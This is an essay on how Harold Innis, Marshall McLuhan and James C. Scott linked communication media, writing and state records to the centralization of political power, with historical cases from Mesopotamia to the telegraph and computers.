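# Harold Innis, Marshall McLuhan and James C. Scott on communication technology and central power

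## Innis on media that last and media that travel

Harold Innis, Marshall McLuhan and James C. Scott each wrote about how the means of storing and sending information affect where political power lies. Innis (1894–1952), a Canadian economic historian, argued around 1950 that the physical properties of a medium (the material or technology that carries a message, such as clay, papyrus, print or radio) help determine whether power gathers at a centre or stays scattered. McLuhan, a literary scholar who also taught in Toronto, adopted Innis's approach but drew different conclusions about electric media. Scott, an American political scientist who worked separately, focused on the state and argued that writing and standard records let officials see, tax and command the people under them. Writers on artificial intelligence have since drawn on all three in asking whether AI will centralize power.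 Centralization here means the movement of decisions to one centre, whereas hierarchy means ranking within a group of any size.

Innis came to the history of communication late, after making his name at the University of Toronto with studies of Canada's staples, the raw goods such as fur and cod that a frontier economy sells to distant markets. Through that work he had learned to look at transport routes and at what a centre takes from its margins. In 1946 Oxford invited him to lecture on the economic history of the British Empire. Buxton recounts in *Reading Empire and Communications* that Innis's hosts left the choice of subject to him, and that he gave six lectures on empires and their media between 12 and 24 May 1948. The lectures became *Empire and Communications* in 1950. He published a volume of essays, *The Bias of Communication*, in 1951, the year before he died.

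In *The Bias of Communication*, the article that later gave his book its title, Innis (1949) observed that a heavy and durable medium may be "better suited to the dissemination of knowledge over time than over space", while a light and easily carried one tends to be better suited to space. His central term, bias, refers to this tendency, not to partiality. He linked time-biased media, such as stone and clay, to religion, tradition and decentralization, and space-biased media, such as papyrus and paper, to administration and central rule over territory.

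In a passage of *Empire and Communications* that Comor (2017) quotes in *Ubiquitous Media and Monopolies of Knowledge*, Innis tied time-biased media to "decentralization and hierarchical types of institutions", so by "decentralized" he did not mean "free". A country of small temple towns, each with its own god and chief priest, would have both features. No capital gives orders to all the towns, but each town has a strict hierarchy in which a farmer cannot rise. Space-biased media go with a stronger centre and, often, more social mobility. In Rome, for example, freed slaves ran much of the emperors' correspondence in the first century, and the emperor Vespasian recruited his governing class from the whole empire.

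### From the material to the empire

Innis starts with a material's weight, durability and availability, then turns to the skill that writing requires. A script with hundreds of signs takes years to learn, so few people learn it, usually priests or officials. In *The Bias of Communication*, Innis (1951) wrote that such a script "becomes the possession of a special class" and so supports aristocratic rule. Material and skill together suit some kinds of rule better than others. For example, a ruler can send orders to a distant province on light sheets, while a text cut in stone stays in place but outlasts the person who ordered it.

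Whoever controls the dominant medium, or the skill of using it, acquires what Innis called a monopoly of knowledge. He took the word "monopoly" from economics and meant it fairly literally. Comor explains the term as control over both the information people can get and how they interpret it. Innis thought such monopolies grew rigid over time. After long use of one medium, he believed, a civilization would find it very difficult to maintain "life and flexibility", and the advantages of a new medium would then become hard to resist.

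New media often begin outside the centres that control the old ones. Cuneiform and hieroglyphics protected the priests of Babylonia and Egypt because outsiders could not read them. Traders and small peoples on the fringes of both had more use for a simple script. In Innis's account, Semitic groups in contact with Egypt before 1500 BC borrowed its simplest signs and dropped the rest, which led to the Phoenician alphabet of twenty-two consonants. Printing began in Germany, out of reach of the copyists' guilds that dominated the book trade in the great cities. Germany also had too many rulers for any one of them to stop printing. Economists will recognise the pattern, since newcomers have less invested in the old technique than incumbents do.

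A state has to reach across territory and outlive its present ruler, and Innis doubted that one medium could do both. He wrote in *Empire and Communications*, "Empires persist by overcoming the bias of media which overemphasizes either dimension". A lasting empire therefore needs to balance two media with opposite biases.

Innis most admired the balance the Greeks struck between speech and writing. Before they had much writing, they had a strong oral tradition, meaning knowledge that people keep and change through speech and memory. When they adopted the Phoenician alphabet, they turned five of its letters into vowels so that it could record what reciters sang. The script was too easy for any priesthood to monopolise, and papyrus arrived from Egypt too irregularly for written texts to displace speech. Innis credited this mixture with Greek drama and the adaptable law of the Athenian reformers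 Solon and Cleisthenes. He thought that writing had destroyed the vitality of the oral tradition by the fourth century BC.

### Rome on papyrus, the church on parchment

The most detailed example in the 1949 essay runs from the Roman bureaucracy to the medieval church. Roman officials wrote on papyrus, a light material that the Egyptians made from a marsh plant of the Nile delta. Control of Egypt gave Rome a steady supply, and officials could send accounts and orders across a territory that stretched from Britain to Mesopotamia. Innis connected the spread of writing with the codification of Roman law, the growth of a paid civil service and the shift from republic to empire.

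Papyrus did not give the emperors continuity. Rolls were fragile, but the larger problem was that each new dynasty had to find some reason why anyone should obey it. Emperors tried one religious support after another, including worship of themselves and, in 274, a shrine to Sol Invictus, the unconquered sun. Christians meanwhile had taken up the parchment codex, a book of bound pages made from animal skin. It lasted, it could hold a large body of scripture, and a reader could find a passage without unrolling several yards of text. When Constantine gave the church his support in the fourth century, the empire acquired an institution that could last. Innis attributed the long life of the Byzantine Empire, the eastern half of Rome, to a compromise between an administration built on papyrus and a church built on parchment.

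The west lost this balance. The western empire fell in 476, Arab armies took Egypt in the seventh century, and parchment replaced papyrus in western Europe at roughly the time the Carolingian kings displaced the Merovingians. Large parchment books took so long to copy that no library had many of them, but monasteries all over Europe could own a few. An older text survived only if someone copied it from papyrus onto parchment, and the church had most of the copyists. Innis called the result a thorough system of censorship, in which Christian writing survived, much pagan writing was lost, and religion gained at the expense of law. The church's monopoly lasted until cities, universities and lawyers gained a cheaper medium of their own in paper, a Chinese invention that reached Europe through Baghdad and the Muslim world.

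Innis did not separate two mechanisms in this story, portability and supply. A light medium lets a centre govern distant places. Supply matters because papyrus came from one region, so whoever held the Nile delta could ration it, whereas anyone with sheep or calves could make parchment. According to Innis, the kings of Pergamum in Asia Minor turned to parchment on a large scale because Egypt had banned the export of papyrus to them.

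Parchment is durable but not especially heavy, and Innis himself remarked that monks could move parchment books over long distances to safety. On portability alone, it should have suited a far-flung administration about as well as papyrus did. The argument that parchment favored a decentralized Europe therefore has to rest mostly on supply. But even though papyrus came from a single source, Egypt, its supply was not necessarily under central control. Under Augustus, the growing and selling of papyrus passed into private hands, and the ruler of Egypt could restrict the trade but did not always do so.

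### Cases that strain the theory

Egypt, the first empire in Innis's sequence, fits his definitions badly. Stone is the clearest example of a time-biased medium, yet the kings who built in stone were the most absolute Egypt ever had, and by his account all arable land belonged to them. Royal authority declined as papyrus came into wider use. Priests gained power, and after about 2000 BC ordinary people gained religious and political rights. The number of scribes grew, so the administration reached further, but the king was losing his absolute power as the lighter medium spread. Innis's explanation was that the Nile had already centralized the country, because someone had to predict the flood and direct the work, and that the pyramids and their inscriptions served to make the monarchy last. He may well be right, but this explanation attributes Egypt's centralization to the river rather than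 to a medium.

Hammurabi's Babylon shows the same difficulty more clearly. Hammurabi ruled a territorial state with one capital, one calendar and one body of written law, and he had the laws carved in stone. Innis said the purpose was uniformity across a large empire. A defender can reasonably reply that the stone was for display and authority, while clay tablets were used for everyday letters and contracts. But Innis also described the later stability of Babylonia as a compromise between a monarchy based on stone and a religion based on clay. Both materials are heavy and durable, so both are time-biased. If they can balance each other, the difference between them must lie in who used them, the palace or the temple, and not in the physical properties on which Innis based his argument.

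Print poses the opposite problem for the theory. It helped divide Europe along national lines, although a medium as light, cheap and easy to transport as printed paper might be expected to help someone rule the continent from a single capital. Innis described how printers had run through the old manuscripts by the end of the fifteenth century and sought new customers among people who read no Latin. William Caxton, the first English printer, complained that English differed from shire to shire and settled on a single form that most buyers would understand. Luther and Tyndale translated the Bible into German and English, and French became an official language after 1539. By 1600, the alphabet and the press had supplied a basis for what Innis called "divisive nationalism".

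Whether this counts as centralization depends on the map one uses. Within France or England, print helped to pull regions together around one language and one government. Across Europe it weakened the Latin church and hardened the borders between peoples. A sheet of paper may go anywhere, but it works only on those who can read what is on it. Policy mattered too. The French crown suppressed publications at home while it encouraged exports of paper, and so it supplied the presses of Holland and Switzerland, whose books smugglers then carried back into France. None of this contradicts the idea of a space-biased medium outright. It does mean that "print centralizes" is not a usable statement until someone says over what territory. (Innis expected radio to push back towards the centre.)

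Innis treated the Egyptian calendar as a foundation of absolute monarchy, and he reported a claim that the Egyptians had worked out the length of the year as early as 4241 BC. Egyptologists have long since abandoned that date. The historian Eduard Meyer calculated it by counting back through the cycle of about 1,460 years in which the 365-day Egyptian year drifts out of step with the rising of the star Sirius and back. The date falls roughly a thousand years before the earliest known Egyptian writing. Scholars now generally place the civil calendar in the early third millennium BC, when Egypt already had a single king, so the calendar looks more like a tool of the monarchy than a cause of it.

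Innis's account of papyrus matters more because much of his argument depends on it. In 1949 he wrote that the spread of Islam "cut off" papyrus exports; elsewhere he said only that it reduced them, which is nearer the truth. Egypt under Arab rule went on making papyrus and selling it abroad, and the popes' secretaries were still writing on it in the eleventh century. The Frankish royal court did change to parchment in the later seventh century. But if papyrus was still on sale, the change needs some other explanation. One obvious possibility is that a weaker court wrote fewer documents and found local skins good enough. In that case, political fragmentation caused the change in medium. The early history of the codex is also a problem for his argument. Most surviving Christian books of the second and third centuries are papyrus codices. They come largely from Egypt, where dry ground preserves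 papyrus, so they may not be typical, but they suggest that the format helped the Christians at least as much as parchment did.

### Determinism, and what could count against Innis

Critics most often accuse Innis of technological determinism, the view that a technology produces social results by itself. *Harold Innis and 'The Bias of Communication'* (Comor, 2001) sets out the main versions of this charge. Carolyn Marvin wrote in 1983 that Innis jumps from a technological fact to a social effect, and that the meaning of a device lies in the uses a society finds for it. Richard Collins also objected that Innis never isolates the effect of communication from that of law, family or army, and offers no testable propositions.

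Comor replies that both critics misunderstand what kind of concept bias is. Innis first used the word in 1935 to describe social scientists' habits of mind, and he meant it as an aid to noticing those habits. His "media" came to include institutions such as the university and the price system as well as materials. On this reading, new media usually appear when a powerful group is losing control and looks for a way to regain it, so a medium is one element in a struggle over knowledge, wealth and force. In the later essay, Comor points to the verbs Innis used when he wrote that media "favour" one outcome or that empires "tended" to flourish under certain conditions. He draws there on A. John Watson's 2006 study of Innis, which gives most weight to the tension between power and knowledge. In this account, rulers need original thinking, much of which comes from the margins, but they prefer the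 kind that helps them administer, and a civilization that loses the other kind is heading for collapse.

This reading of Innis is mostly right. In the preface to his 1951 essays, Innis said that changes in communication also follow from changes in what people attend to, so influence runs both ways, and he admitted that "I may have extended the theory of monopoly to undue limits". But Comor goes too far in saying that Innis always took pains to write in terms of tendency, and Marvin's objection has some basis in what Innis wrote. In the 1949 essay, he stated bluntly that the uneven spread of American newspaper technology "destroyed the unity of Europe" and contributed to the First World War.

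Defending bias as only an aid to noticing things greatly weakens Marvin's objection but strengthens Collins's, because people can judge how helpful such an aid is but cannot refute it.

The problem is worst with balance. If an empire's survival is the only sign that its media were balanced, no empire could count against the theory. Innis inferred from Byzantium's survival that its media were in balance, and from the fall of Assyria and Persia that they had attended to space and neglected time. In his account, Greece balanced speech against writing and produced a brilliant culture that could not hold together politically, which is a different sort of success from Byzantium's. China had paper, a demanding script and a class of scholar-officials, and Innis judged that this arrangement failed the test of time because the Mongols ruled the country from 1280 to 1368. The script and the scholar-officials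 both outlived Mongol rule.

To better test Innis's argument, a historian would have to classify each medium by weight, durability and source of supply before looking at the politics, then measure centralization separately, for instance by the share of taxes that reached the capital or the share of local officials whom the capital appointed. The change of medium would have to come before the change in rule. Even then, the surviving evidence is lopsided, as Innis warned, because clay and stone last and most papyrus has rotted. A series of cases in which power dispersed before the medium changed would count heavily against him, as would a series of long-lived states that relied on one kind of medium.

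Byzantium is a fair test of Innis's claim that papyrus in the offices and parchment in the church sustained the empire. It lost Egypt for good in the 640s, and with it control of the papyrus supply. If Innis was right, the civil administration should have decayed much faster than the church over the next few generations. The empire did shrink badly in the seventh century, but the loss of its richest provinces to invasion is enough to explain that, and what was left kept a capital, a tax system and salaried officials for centuries. Innis could answer that other materials replaced papyrus. Perhaps they did, but then almost any reasonably light material would have served, and the particular bias of papyrus explains much less than he thought.

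## Whether electric media centralize power: Innis and McLuhan

Innis extended his history of media into his own century. At the end of the 1949 essay, he attributed a different effect to each of newspapers, the telegraph and radio. Later writers tend to overlook these differences. For instance, the media scholar Chris Chesher, in *Binding Time in Digital Civilisations*, lists all three together as centralized media that Innis associated with empire.

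The railway had strengthened the influence of London's newspapers over the rest of England, presumably because early trains delivered them to provincial towns. The telegraph ended this by encouraging provincial papers to compete after 1868, since an editor in Leeds no longer had to wait for the London press for news. In the United States, Innis wrote, the telegraph destroyed "the monopoly of political centres", which he thought helped cause the Civil War. Newspapers strongly influenced their readers' sense of time but had less influence over territory, because each served a region. Only radio clearly favoured the centre, and Innis expected it to bring planning and bureaucracy.

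If that is right, electricity itself cannot be the cause of centralized power. A telegraph line supplied news to hundreds of editors, who each chose what to print, while a radio station sends one speaker's voice straight to listeners.

In *A Plea for Time*, a lecture at the University of New Brunswick, Innis (1950) gave examples of politicians using radio. In 1924 Al Smith, the governor of New York, appealed to the public by radio and got legislation past Republican opponents. Franklin Roosevelt did the same on a larger scale and even welcomed the newspapers' hostility, which he could exploit. Hitler could reach German speakers across national borders in Austria and Czechoslovakia, whether or not they could read. Innis concluded that "within language units centralization and coherence became conspicuous", while instability between those units grew more dangerous.

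Innis thought radio had helped Hitler rise to power, but until January 1933 the German state controlled broadcasting and kept the Nazis largely off the air. Radio benefits whoever controls the transmitters, and in 1932 Hitler's opponents still did. Radio became far more useful to him once he was in office and had the stations.

In the lecture, Innis also complained of "present-mindedness", a society's inability to think past the immediate future. He blamed newspapers first, because they need excitement to sell again the next day and their advertisers need readers who want things now. Radio, in his view, then added to the demand for the superficial and short-lived. Innis thought that hardly anyone in North America could take a serious interest in how Western civilization would stand in the year 2000.

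Churches and other old institutions had once claimed authority over long stretches of time. Innis argued that as they lost this authority, the state rapidly extended its control. He did not spell out why, but one plausible reason is that nobody else was left who could hold a government to commitments that outlasted the current emergency.

Innis was inconsistent about radio and time, however. In 1949 he expected radio to force a concern with continuity, but a year later he wrote that radio and newspapers were destroying time. He partly reconciled these views by citing flood control and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal scheme of dams and power stations, as central planning that did look ahead, though he attributed most of it to emergencies.

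In *Harold Innis and the Empire of Speed* (1999), the political scientist Ronald Deibert took up Innis's observation from the 1940s that newspapers depended on speed and had promoted railways, telegraph lines, cables and airlines to increase it. Deibert argued that by the 1990s, as capital moved around the world day and night, control of tempo increasingly mattered more than control of territory.

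### McLuhan's centres without margins

McLuhan also started from speed, arguing in the chapter "Roads and Paper Routes" of *Understanding Media* (1964) that faster messages let a central authority act at a greater distance. He called the result a centre-margin structure, in which the margin supplies raw materials and the centre sends back finished goods, officials and orders. Roads, the alphabet and papyrus made this structure possible for Rome, and print later established it more thoroughly by making people and territory more uniform.

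Ancient rulers behaved as if McLuhan was right about roads. The historian Daniel Headrick describes how Darius of Persia built a 2,700-kilometre road from Susa to Sardis and posted fresh horses along it for his couriers, and how Roman couriers carried government messages through a similar network of relay stations. But McLuhan's account of Rome is careless. He claimed that the Roman centre had collapsed by the fifth century and blamed a Muslim blockade of papyrus, which could only have happened about two centuries later.

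A centre can also outgrow its means of communication. McLuhan's example was the thirteen American colonies. As they developed their own economy and society, they wanted to become centres themselves. Britain tried to tighten its control, but ships were too slow to maintain it, and the colonies broke away.

McLuhan concluded that electric media would not solve Britain's problem: "Electric speeds create centers everywhere." Until the telegraph, he said, information was tied to solid goods such as stone and papyrus. His reasoning seems to be that when someone had to carry information, distant towns learned things late and answered late, so the people at the junction of the routes knew most, but once it arrives everywhere at the same moment, no place has a head start. In *The Humanities in the Electronic Age* (1961), McLuhan applied this to the Cold War and called Cuba and Laos centres as much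 as London, Moscow or Washington.

McLuhan's two claims about speed are in tension. If faster messages extend the reach of a capital, the fastest messages should extend it furthest. He needed a point at which the effect reverses, and he put it where communication becomes instant. Electric media, he said, extend the human nervous system, whereas roads and wheels had extended the body. This is more an image than an argument, and a nervous system is an odd image for a world without a centre. The American communication scholar James Carey, in *Space, Time, and Communications*, made the obvious reply when he criticized earlier writers who compared society to an organism. Even an organism has a brain, he argued, and some region or group would end up directing the nerves.

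McLuhan made his claim conditional on "simultaneity of access to information", and in *Understanding Media* he warned that large differences in speed within an organization cause serious conflict. But equal access is a large assumption. Even when everyone hears the news at once, only some people have an army or a budget with which to respond.

### The quarrel over radio

McLuhan addressed the disagreement in his introduction to a 1964 edition of *The Bias of Communication*, reprinted in *Essential McLuhan* as *Media and Cultural Change*. He expressed admiration for Innis but called his view of radio a "mistake" and blamed it on the conventional opinion of the time. He wrote that electric media are "profoundly decentralizing and separatist" in their effects.

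Innis's argument about radio begins with the divisions that print had left between languages, classes and regions. Radio crosses class lines because listeners don't need to be able to read, and one person can use it to address everyone who understands the language. A politician who can do this depends much less on editors and legislators to pass on the message, and can use public opinion to pressure them. As a result, the leader and his officials make more of the decisions.

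McLuhan began instead with the senses. He held that visual media, whether papyrus or print, train people to treat space as continuous and uniform, which hearing does not do, and that a centre needs this uniformity to organize its margins. He pointed out that Innis had repeatedly shown in his own histories that the eye binds space and the ear binds time. Because radio works through the ear and is present everywhere at once, it should produce many centres, and the group it forms should be less like a nation than a tribe, a close circle of people who feel they are kin.

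Innis and McLuhan disagree about whether a medium's reach is enough to centralize power. McLuhan complained that Innis assumed that extending information over space centralizes power "regardless of the human faculty" involved. As Carey put it in a 1967 essay on the two men, Innis thought communication technology mainly affected social organization, while McLuhan thought it mainly affected the senses and thought. Chesher draws a similar contrast between media as extensions of an individual's faculties and media as the material basis of a whole society's memory. The difference matters in practice because a historian can check who gave orders to whom but will struggle to establish what radio did to the balance between sight and hearing.

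McLuhan caught an inconsistency in Innis, who had praised Greek speech as a check on written empires but in one passage attributed radio's centralizing effect to its appeal to the ear. Unlike a Greek citizen listening to a speaker, someone listening to Hitler on the radio could not reply. Radio might centralize power for that reason and because of the number of transmitters, and neither has much to do with which sense is involved. Innis's conclusion still holds on those grounds, though he gave a poor reason for it.

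McLuhan's remarks on radio are hard to fit to his theory. *A dictionary of Marshall McLuhan's quotations* reproduces a passage in which he wrote of radio's "almost instant reversal of individualism into collectivism, Fascist or Marxist". Yet Fascist and Marxist governments were among the most centralized in history. He could fairly answer that tribes have chiefs, and that a world of hostile tribes is still more divided than an empire. But this answer brings him close to Innis, who also expected cohesion inside each language group and conflict between them. When a German speaker in Czechoslovakia tuned in to Berlin in 1938, the government in Prague lost some of its hold and the one in Berlin gained some, so whether radio decentralized power depends on which government is considered.

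### The telegraph in the newsroom and the empire

The telegraph makes a better test, since it was in use for a century before either man wrote about it. Carey reports that Innis's later work gave a longer account of newspapers than the 1949 essay. The telegraph did strengthen the local and regional press in America at first, but wire services and newspaper chains then undercut that press. An editor in Ohio could get the news without waiting for the New York papers, but so could every rival, and they were all buying it from the same few agencies. As a result, far fewer people chose what counted as news, even though there were still many publishers.

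New York was a centre of communication before the telegraph. Before the Revolution, the colonies generally communicated with one another through London. Carey describes how New York took London's place in the early nineteenth century, helped by its shipping, the Hudson River and the Erie Canal. A railway from Chicago to New Orleans later drew trade away from St. Louis and its natural partner, Baltimore. Southern cities had such poor links with each other that they communicated through New York. The telegraph, wire services and broadcasting altered these routes, but New York stayed at the centre of them. This counts heavily against McLuhan, because the margins remained after instant communication arrived. It also suggests that a centre that already has money and connections is well placed to take over a new medium.

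Carey made a stronger claim about empires in another essay, on the telegraph. He argued that the cable, backed by a navy, let an imperial capital dictate to its margins instead of merely responding to them. A war that began shortly before the cable reached the Cape illustrates the claim. In January 1879 Sir Bartle Frere, the British high commissioner in South Africa, started a war with the Zulu kingdom that the cabinet in London did not want. News of the British defeat at Isandlwana took almost three weeks to reach London. The line opened at the end of that year, and after that a governor who wanted a war would have found it much harder to claim that he had no time to consult the government.

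The telegraph made it harder, but not impossible, for officials abroad to defy London. Francis Younghusband led a British expedition to Tibet in 1904 with a telegraph line covering most of the route back to India, yet at Lhasa he signed a treaty that went beyond his instructions, and his superiors had to reduce its terms afterwards. Telegrams were also expensive, so officials kept them short and used codes that clerks could garble. Letters and memoranda still carried much of the detail. London relied on reports written by the official on the spot, so the cable made it easier for London to forbid something than to know what was going on. In India, merchants, news agencies and nationalists also used the telegraph.

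Examples like these can only suggest the direction of the effect. A proper test would count how often governors acted without asking first, before and after the cable arrived, in colonies that got it in different years. If Carey is right, the count should drop clearly soon after each line opened. The telegraph would explain much less of the decline if the decline had begun earlier, with steamships and regular mail.

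### Computers

Computers fit badly into any scheme with only two kinds of bias. Chesher points out that a clay tablet is one material with one set of properties, while a single document on a laptop may exist in magnets, semiconductors, optical fibre and printed paper. Software adds further variety. A chat program is designed for immediate replies but also keeps a transcript, and a blog puts the newest entry above the archive. Chesher suggests that each internet application arranges space and time differently and is arguably a separate medium, which makes a sweeping account like Innis's hard to sustain.

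Their durability is just as mixed. One early computer, the UNIVAC of 1951, stored its working memory as vibrations in columns of hot mercury and had room for only a thousand computer words. Later storage was much better but still decayed or became obsolete. Chesher cites the computer records of a Bronze Age excavation in London, which had deteriorated more in ten years than the relics had in thousands. A digital file can cross the world in a second, but it may become unreadable in ten years or be copied indefinitely, depending on who looks after it.

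Deibert, like Comor, does not treat the biases as laws, and this looser reading fits computers better than a strict one. Its drawback is that no one can say what bias "the computer" has without describing the particular system and the people who run it.

Chesher's evidence gives more support to Innis's other main idea, the monopoly of knowledge. The first commercial computers went to customers such as the US Census Bureau, the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission, and specialists who knew FORTRAN or COBOL could do things that ordinary users could not. Chesher compares these specialists to the priests who had mastered difficult scripts. Cheap personal computers later became widespread, but firms such as Microsoft, Apple and Adobe gained power by controlling the standards in which millions of people stored their work. Similarly, hard-disk manufacturing largely moved to South East Asia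 while ownership stayed in the United States.

In each of these cases, one kind of power spread while another stayed where it was or became more concentrated. A medium can centralize the power to give orders while dispersing the power to get a hearing, and McLuhan tended to conflate the two. Cuba, his own example of a new centre, shows the difference. In October 1962 the whole world was watching the island and Fidel Castro could broadcast to anyone with a receiver, but Kennedy and Khrushchev settled the missile crisis between themselves, and Castro learned from the news that the missiles were leaving.

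McLuhan's remarks about the United States show the same confusion. McEwen's *McLuhan on 2017 in 1970* quotes a 1970 CBC interview in which he said the country was "falling apart, physically and politically, because of the speed of information". He may have been right that Americans were losing a common picture of themselves. But the federal government was not losing its power to make rules for them, and by the end of that year it had a new agency to regulate their air and water.

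## Scott on writing, records and what a state can see

Even with the telegraph, London depended on its officials' reports. James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) is about this problem of how much a government knows about the people it governs. He called a society legible to the extent that officials can learn about its people, land and goods from standard records. Scott was more interested in the information that comes back to the centre than in the messages that leave it, which were mostly what Innis and McLuhan wrote about.

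### Surnames

Scott summarised the book's argument in *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, using permanent surnames as his main example. Until at least the fourteenth century, most Europeans had only a given name. Neighbours told two Johns apart by adding a trade, a place, a father's name or a trait such as "short", and the addition usually died with its bearer. This worked well in a village, but a tax collector from outside needed local help to tell which John owed what, or whether a John was the one on last year's list, and the helper could easily mislead him.

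In 1427 Florence tried to record the names, ages, homes, land and wealth of everyone in its territory through a tax survey called the catasto. About a third of households in the city gave a second name, compared with a fifth in the secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside. Scott took these shares as a measure of how far the Florentine state reached. Many people in the poorest and most remote districts acquired family names only in the seventeenth century. The survey failed, largely because Tuscans knew its purpose and were slow to cooperate.

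The shares could also reflect the size of the communities. Florence had nearly 40,000 inhabitants, so a second name was useful there even to someone who never met an official, while in a hamlet it was not. The Philippines, which Scott discussed in the book, is a clearer case because the surnames allotted there were useful to clerks but not to neighbours. In 1849 the Spanish governor, Narciso Clavería, issued a catalogue of surnames for local officials to hand out, and in some towns most of the old families still have names that begin with the same letter.

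Once families had fixed, inherited names, a clerk could link a man to his father, his land and his tax debt, and follow him from one year's list to the next. Tax rolls, deeds and conscription lists came to rely on these names. The new names dropped local information that the old ones had carried, and the same happens with roads. In Durham, Connecticut, people call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, while in Guilford they call it the Durham Road. Each name tells residents where the road goes, but the state's name, Route 77, does not. Scott used the Greek word metis for practical knowledge that people gain from experience and that standard records leave out. A modest example is knowing which Giovanni farms which strip, and how well. Villagers also lost some bargaining power, since officials no longer had to ask them who was who.

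### When records lead to disaster

Officials who simplify something on paper are often tempted to simplify the thing itself. Foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony first estimated how much timber their forests held. They then planted new forests of a single species and age, in straight rows, which were much easier to count and cut. Yields were good for nearly a century, then fell steeply because the foresters had cleared away the underbrush and dead wood, and with them much of the animal life that had kept the soil fertile.

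Scott thought it takes more than records to cause a disaster. In *Seeing Like a State* he named four conditions that combine in the worst cases. The state has reduced nature and society to categories it can administer. Its planners hold a "high-modernist" ideology, a strong confidence that science can redesign society from above. The state is authoritarian enough to impose the design, and civil society is too weak to resist.

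Tanzania came close to meeting all four conditions between 1973 and 1976, when Julius Nyerere's government moved at least five million people into planned villages, often far from the fields they knew how to farm. Sweden has compiled population statistics from parish registers since 1749 without attempting anything similar. The list is less useful for prediction because Scott drew it from schemes that had gone badly wrong, so it cannot show how often a state meets all four conditions and avoids disaster.

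### The same tablets, read two ways

In *Against the Grain* (2017), Scott took the argument back to the earliest writing. The oldest tablets from Uruk, in southern Mesopotamia, date from about 3300 to 3100 BC and are mostly lists. Barley, as rations and taxes, is the most frequent subject, followed by war captives and slaves. For more than five hundred years, Mesopotamians used writing essentially for bookkeeping, and only later for myths, hymns and chronicles. At Umma, a city of 10,000 to 20,000 people, officials planned a census by location, age and sex as a basis for the head tax, forced labour and conscription. They also graded fields by size, soil and expected yield to set the tax on them.

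Innis drew nearly the opposite political conclusion from the same material, linking heavy clay to a decentralized society of temple cities. He knew about the temple accounts but valued them mainly because an official's successors could understand them.

Innis asked how far a record travels, while Scott asked what it lets an official read. A grain account does not need to travel, because one clerk writes it at the temple store and another checks it in the same building a month later, so its weight hardly matters. Early Sumer could therefore be centralized within each city but decentralized as a region, and up to this point both men can be right.

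Innis's and Scott's ideas conflict over the Third Dynasty of Ur, which ruled many cities, including Umma, from about 2100 to 2000 BC. Scott described it as heavily centralized, at least on its tablets, although its officials wrote on clay, which Innis thought was hard to transport. Innis could point out that the dynasty lasted barely a century, but the Qin, who unified China in 221 BC and kept their records on much lighter bamboo and wood, lasted only fifteen years. Clay also travelled better than Innis supposed. Early in the second millennium BC, Assyrian merchants sent letters on palm-sized tablets by donkey to Anatolia, about a thousand kilometres away. Scott's question is more useful here, because what the clerks recorded explains more about their power than the weight of the clay does.

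The evidence that officials dominated early writing is strong. In *Writing and the State*, Benati, Carugati and Leon-Ablan (2024) put the number of early Uruk texts at 3,000 to 5,000, nearly all of them administrative. A lost literature from this period is unlikely, because the script did not yet represent speech. There is much less evidence that officials controlled what they listed. Scott warned that clerks forge records and that tidy files can hide disorder, and he doubted that Umma's census covered more than the temple's economy and dependent workers. After about 2000 BC merchants also took up writing, and private archives multiplied.

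### Peoples without writing

Scott had less evidence for his argument that some peoples deliberately avoided writing. *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009) is about the highlands of mainland Southeast Asia and southern China, where he believed many people had fled to escape taxes and conscription in lowland states. Several of these peoples tell stories of having once had writing and lost it. In the Akha version, their ancestors grew hungry while fleeing and ate the buffalo hides it was written on. Scott suggested that such stories might preserve a memory of real literacy. A fleeing group might well have given up writing, since people can revise a spoken genealogy to suit new allies, and it leaves no written record for officials to keep.

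But a people that had never written could tell the same story to explain why its neighbours had books. Hill peoples also used writing against the state. The Yao kept documents in Chinese characters, according to which an emperor had excused them from taxes and forced labour. In 1959 a Hmong farmer, Shong Lue Yang, invented a script that attracted devoted followers, which suggests that they were not averse to writing. Scott may be right, but legends collected centuries after the supposed event cannot prove it.

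In *Against the Grain*, Scott quoted a similar suggestion, which he called speculative, about Mesopotamia's neighbours, who went without writing for some five hundred years after first encountering it. Benati and colleagues have a less dramatic explanation. Northern leaders relied on kinship to enforce obligations, while southern temples managed many unrelated people and so needed formal procedures. The northerners kept using seals and tokens, perhaps because these were enough.

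### Whether writing came before large states

States existed before writing, and the Inka and the Asante built large ones without it. Scott called his chapter section "Writing Makes States", but in it he claimed, more carefully, that even the earliest states needed some systematic numerical record, which could be kept on knotted cords like the Inka quipu.

Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, studied the order of events in Seshat, a historical database, using 285 polities in 30 regions from the Neolithic to just before local industrialization. They used principal component analysis to combine nine measures, including population, territory, writing and money, into a few composite scores. The first score rises with all nine measures and accounts for 77% of the variation. The second rises when writing, texts and money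 develop faster than size. On average, as the first score rose, the second fell, then rose, then fell again, meaning that societies first grew in size, then improved their records and exchange, and then grew in size again.

The Kansai region of Japan followed roughly this path. Its dominant clan was extending its territory in the fifth and sixth centuries, and by about AD 600 the region had a treasury, a script from China and a formal law code. The Inka were the exception. They were the only society in the American sample to become very large, and they had weak scores on writing and money. The pattern is suggestive, but the second score accounts for only 6% of the variation and combines writing with money. The sample also omits the Maya and the Aztecs.

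The political scientist David Stasavage directly tested the link between writing and states in 2021, using a standard sample of 186 societies. According to Benati and colleagues, he found that writing had about as large an effect on state origins as land suited to cereals. But most of his observations date from 1800 to 1950, some five thousand years after the first states. He also found that societies with writing were as likely as others to govern through councils. If that holds for earlier periods, writing may have helped states form without handing decisions to one ruler.

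Neighbouring societies often share a history, so counting each as a separate case exaggerates the evidence. Opie and Atkinson (2025), in *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, tried to correct for this by placing 868 cultures on a family tree of the world's languages and estimating how often societies gained one trait with and without another. They defined a state as a society with at least three levels of authority above the local community. Their data on writing covered only the smaller standard sample, in which 21 of 27 states had writing. Writing and statehood seem to have encouraged each other. Societies with writing became states at an estimated rate of 0.17, against 0.02 for those without it, and states adopted writing at a rate of 0.15, against 0.01 for other societies.

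Their result on tax is weaker. In their model, writing never arises in a society without taxes. Yet 5 of the 53 untaxed societies in the sample had writing, and the model can explain these cases only if the societies or their ancestors once had taxes and gave them up. Peoples also borrow scripts from neighbours who speak unrelated languages, and a language tree does not directly represent such borrowing.

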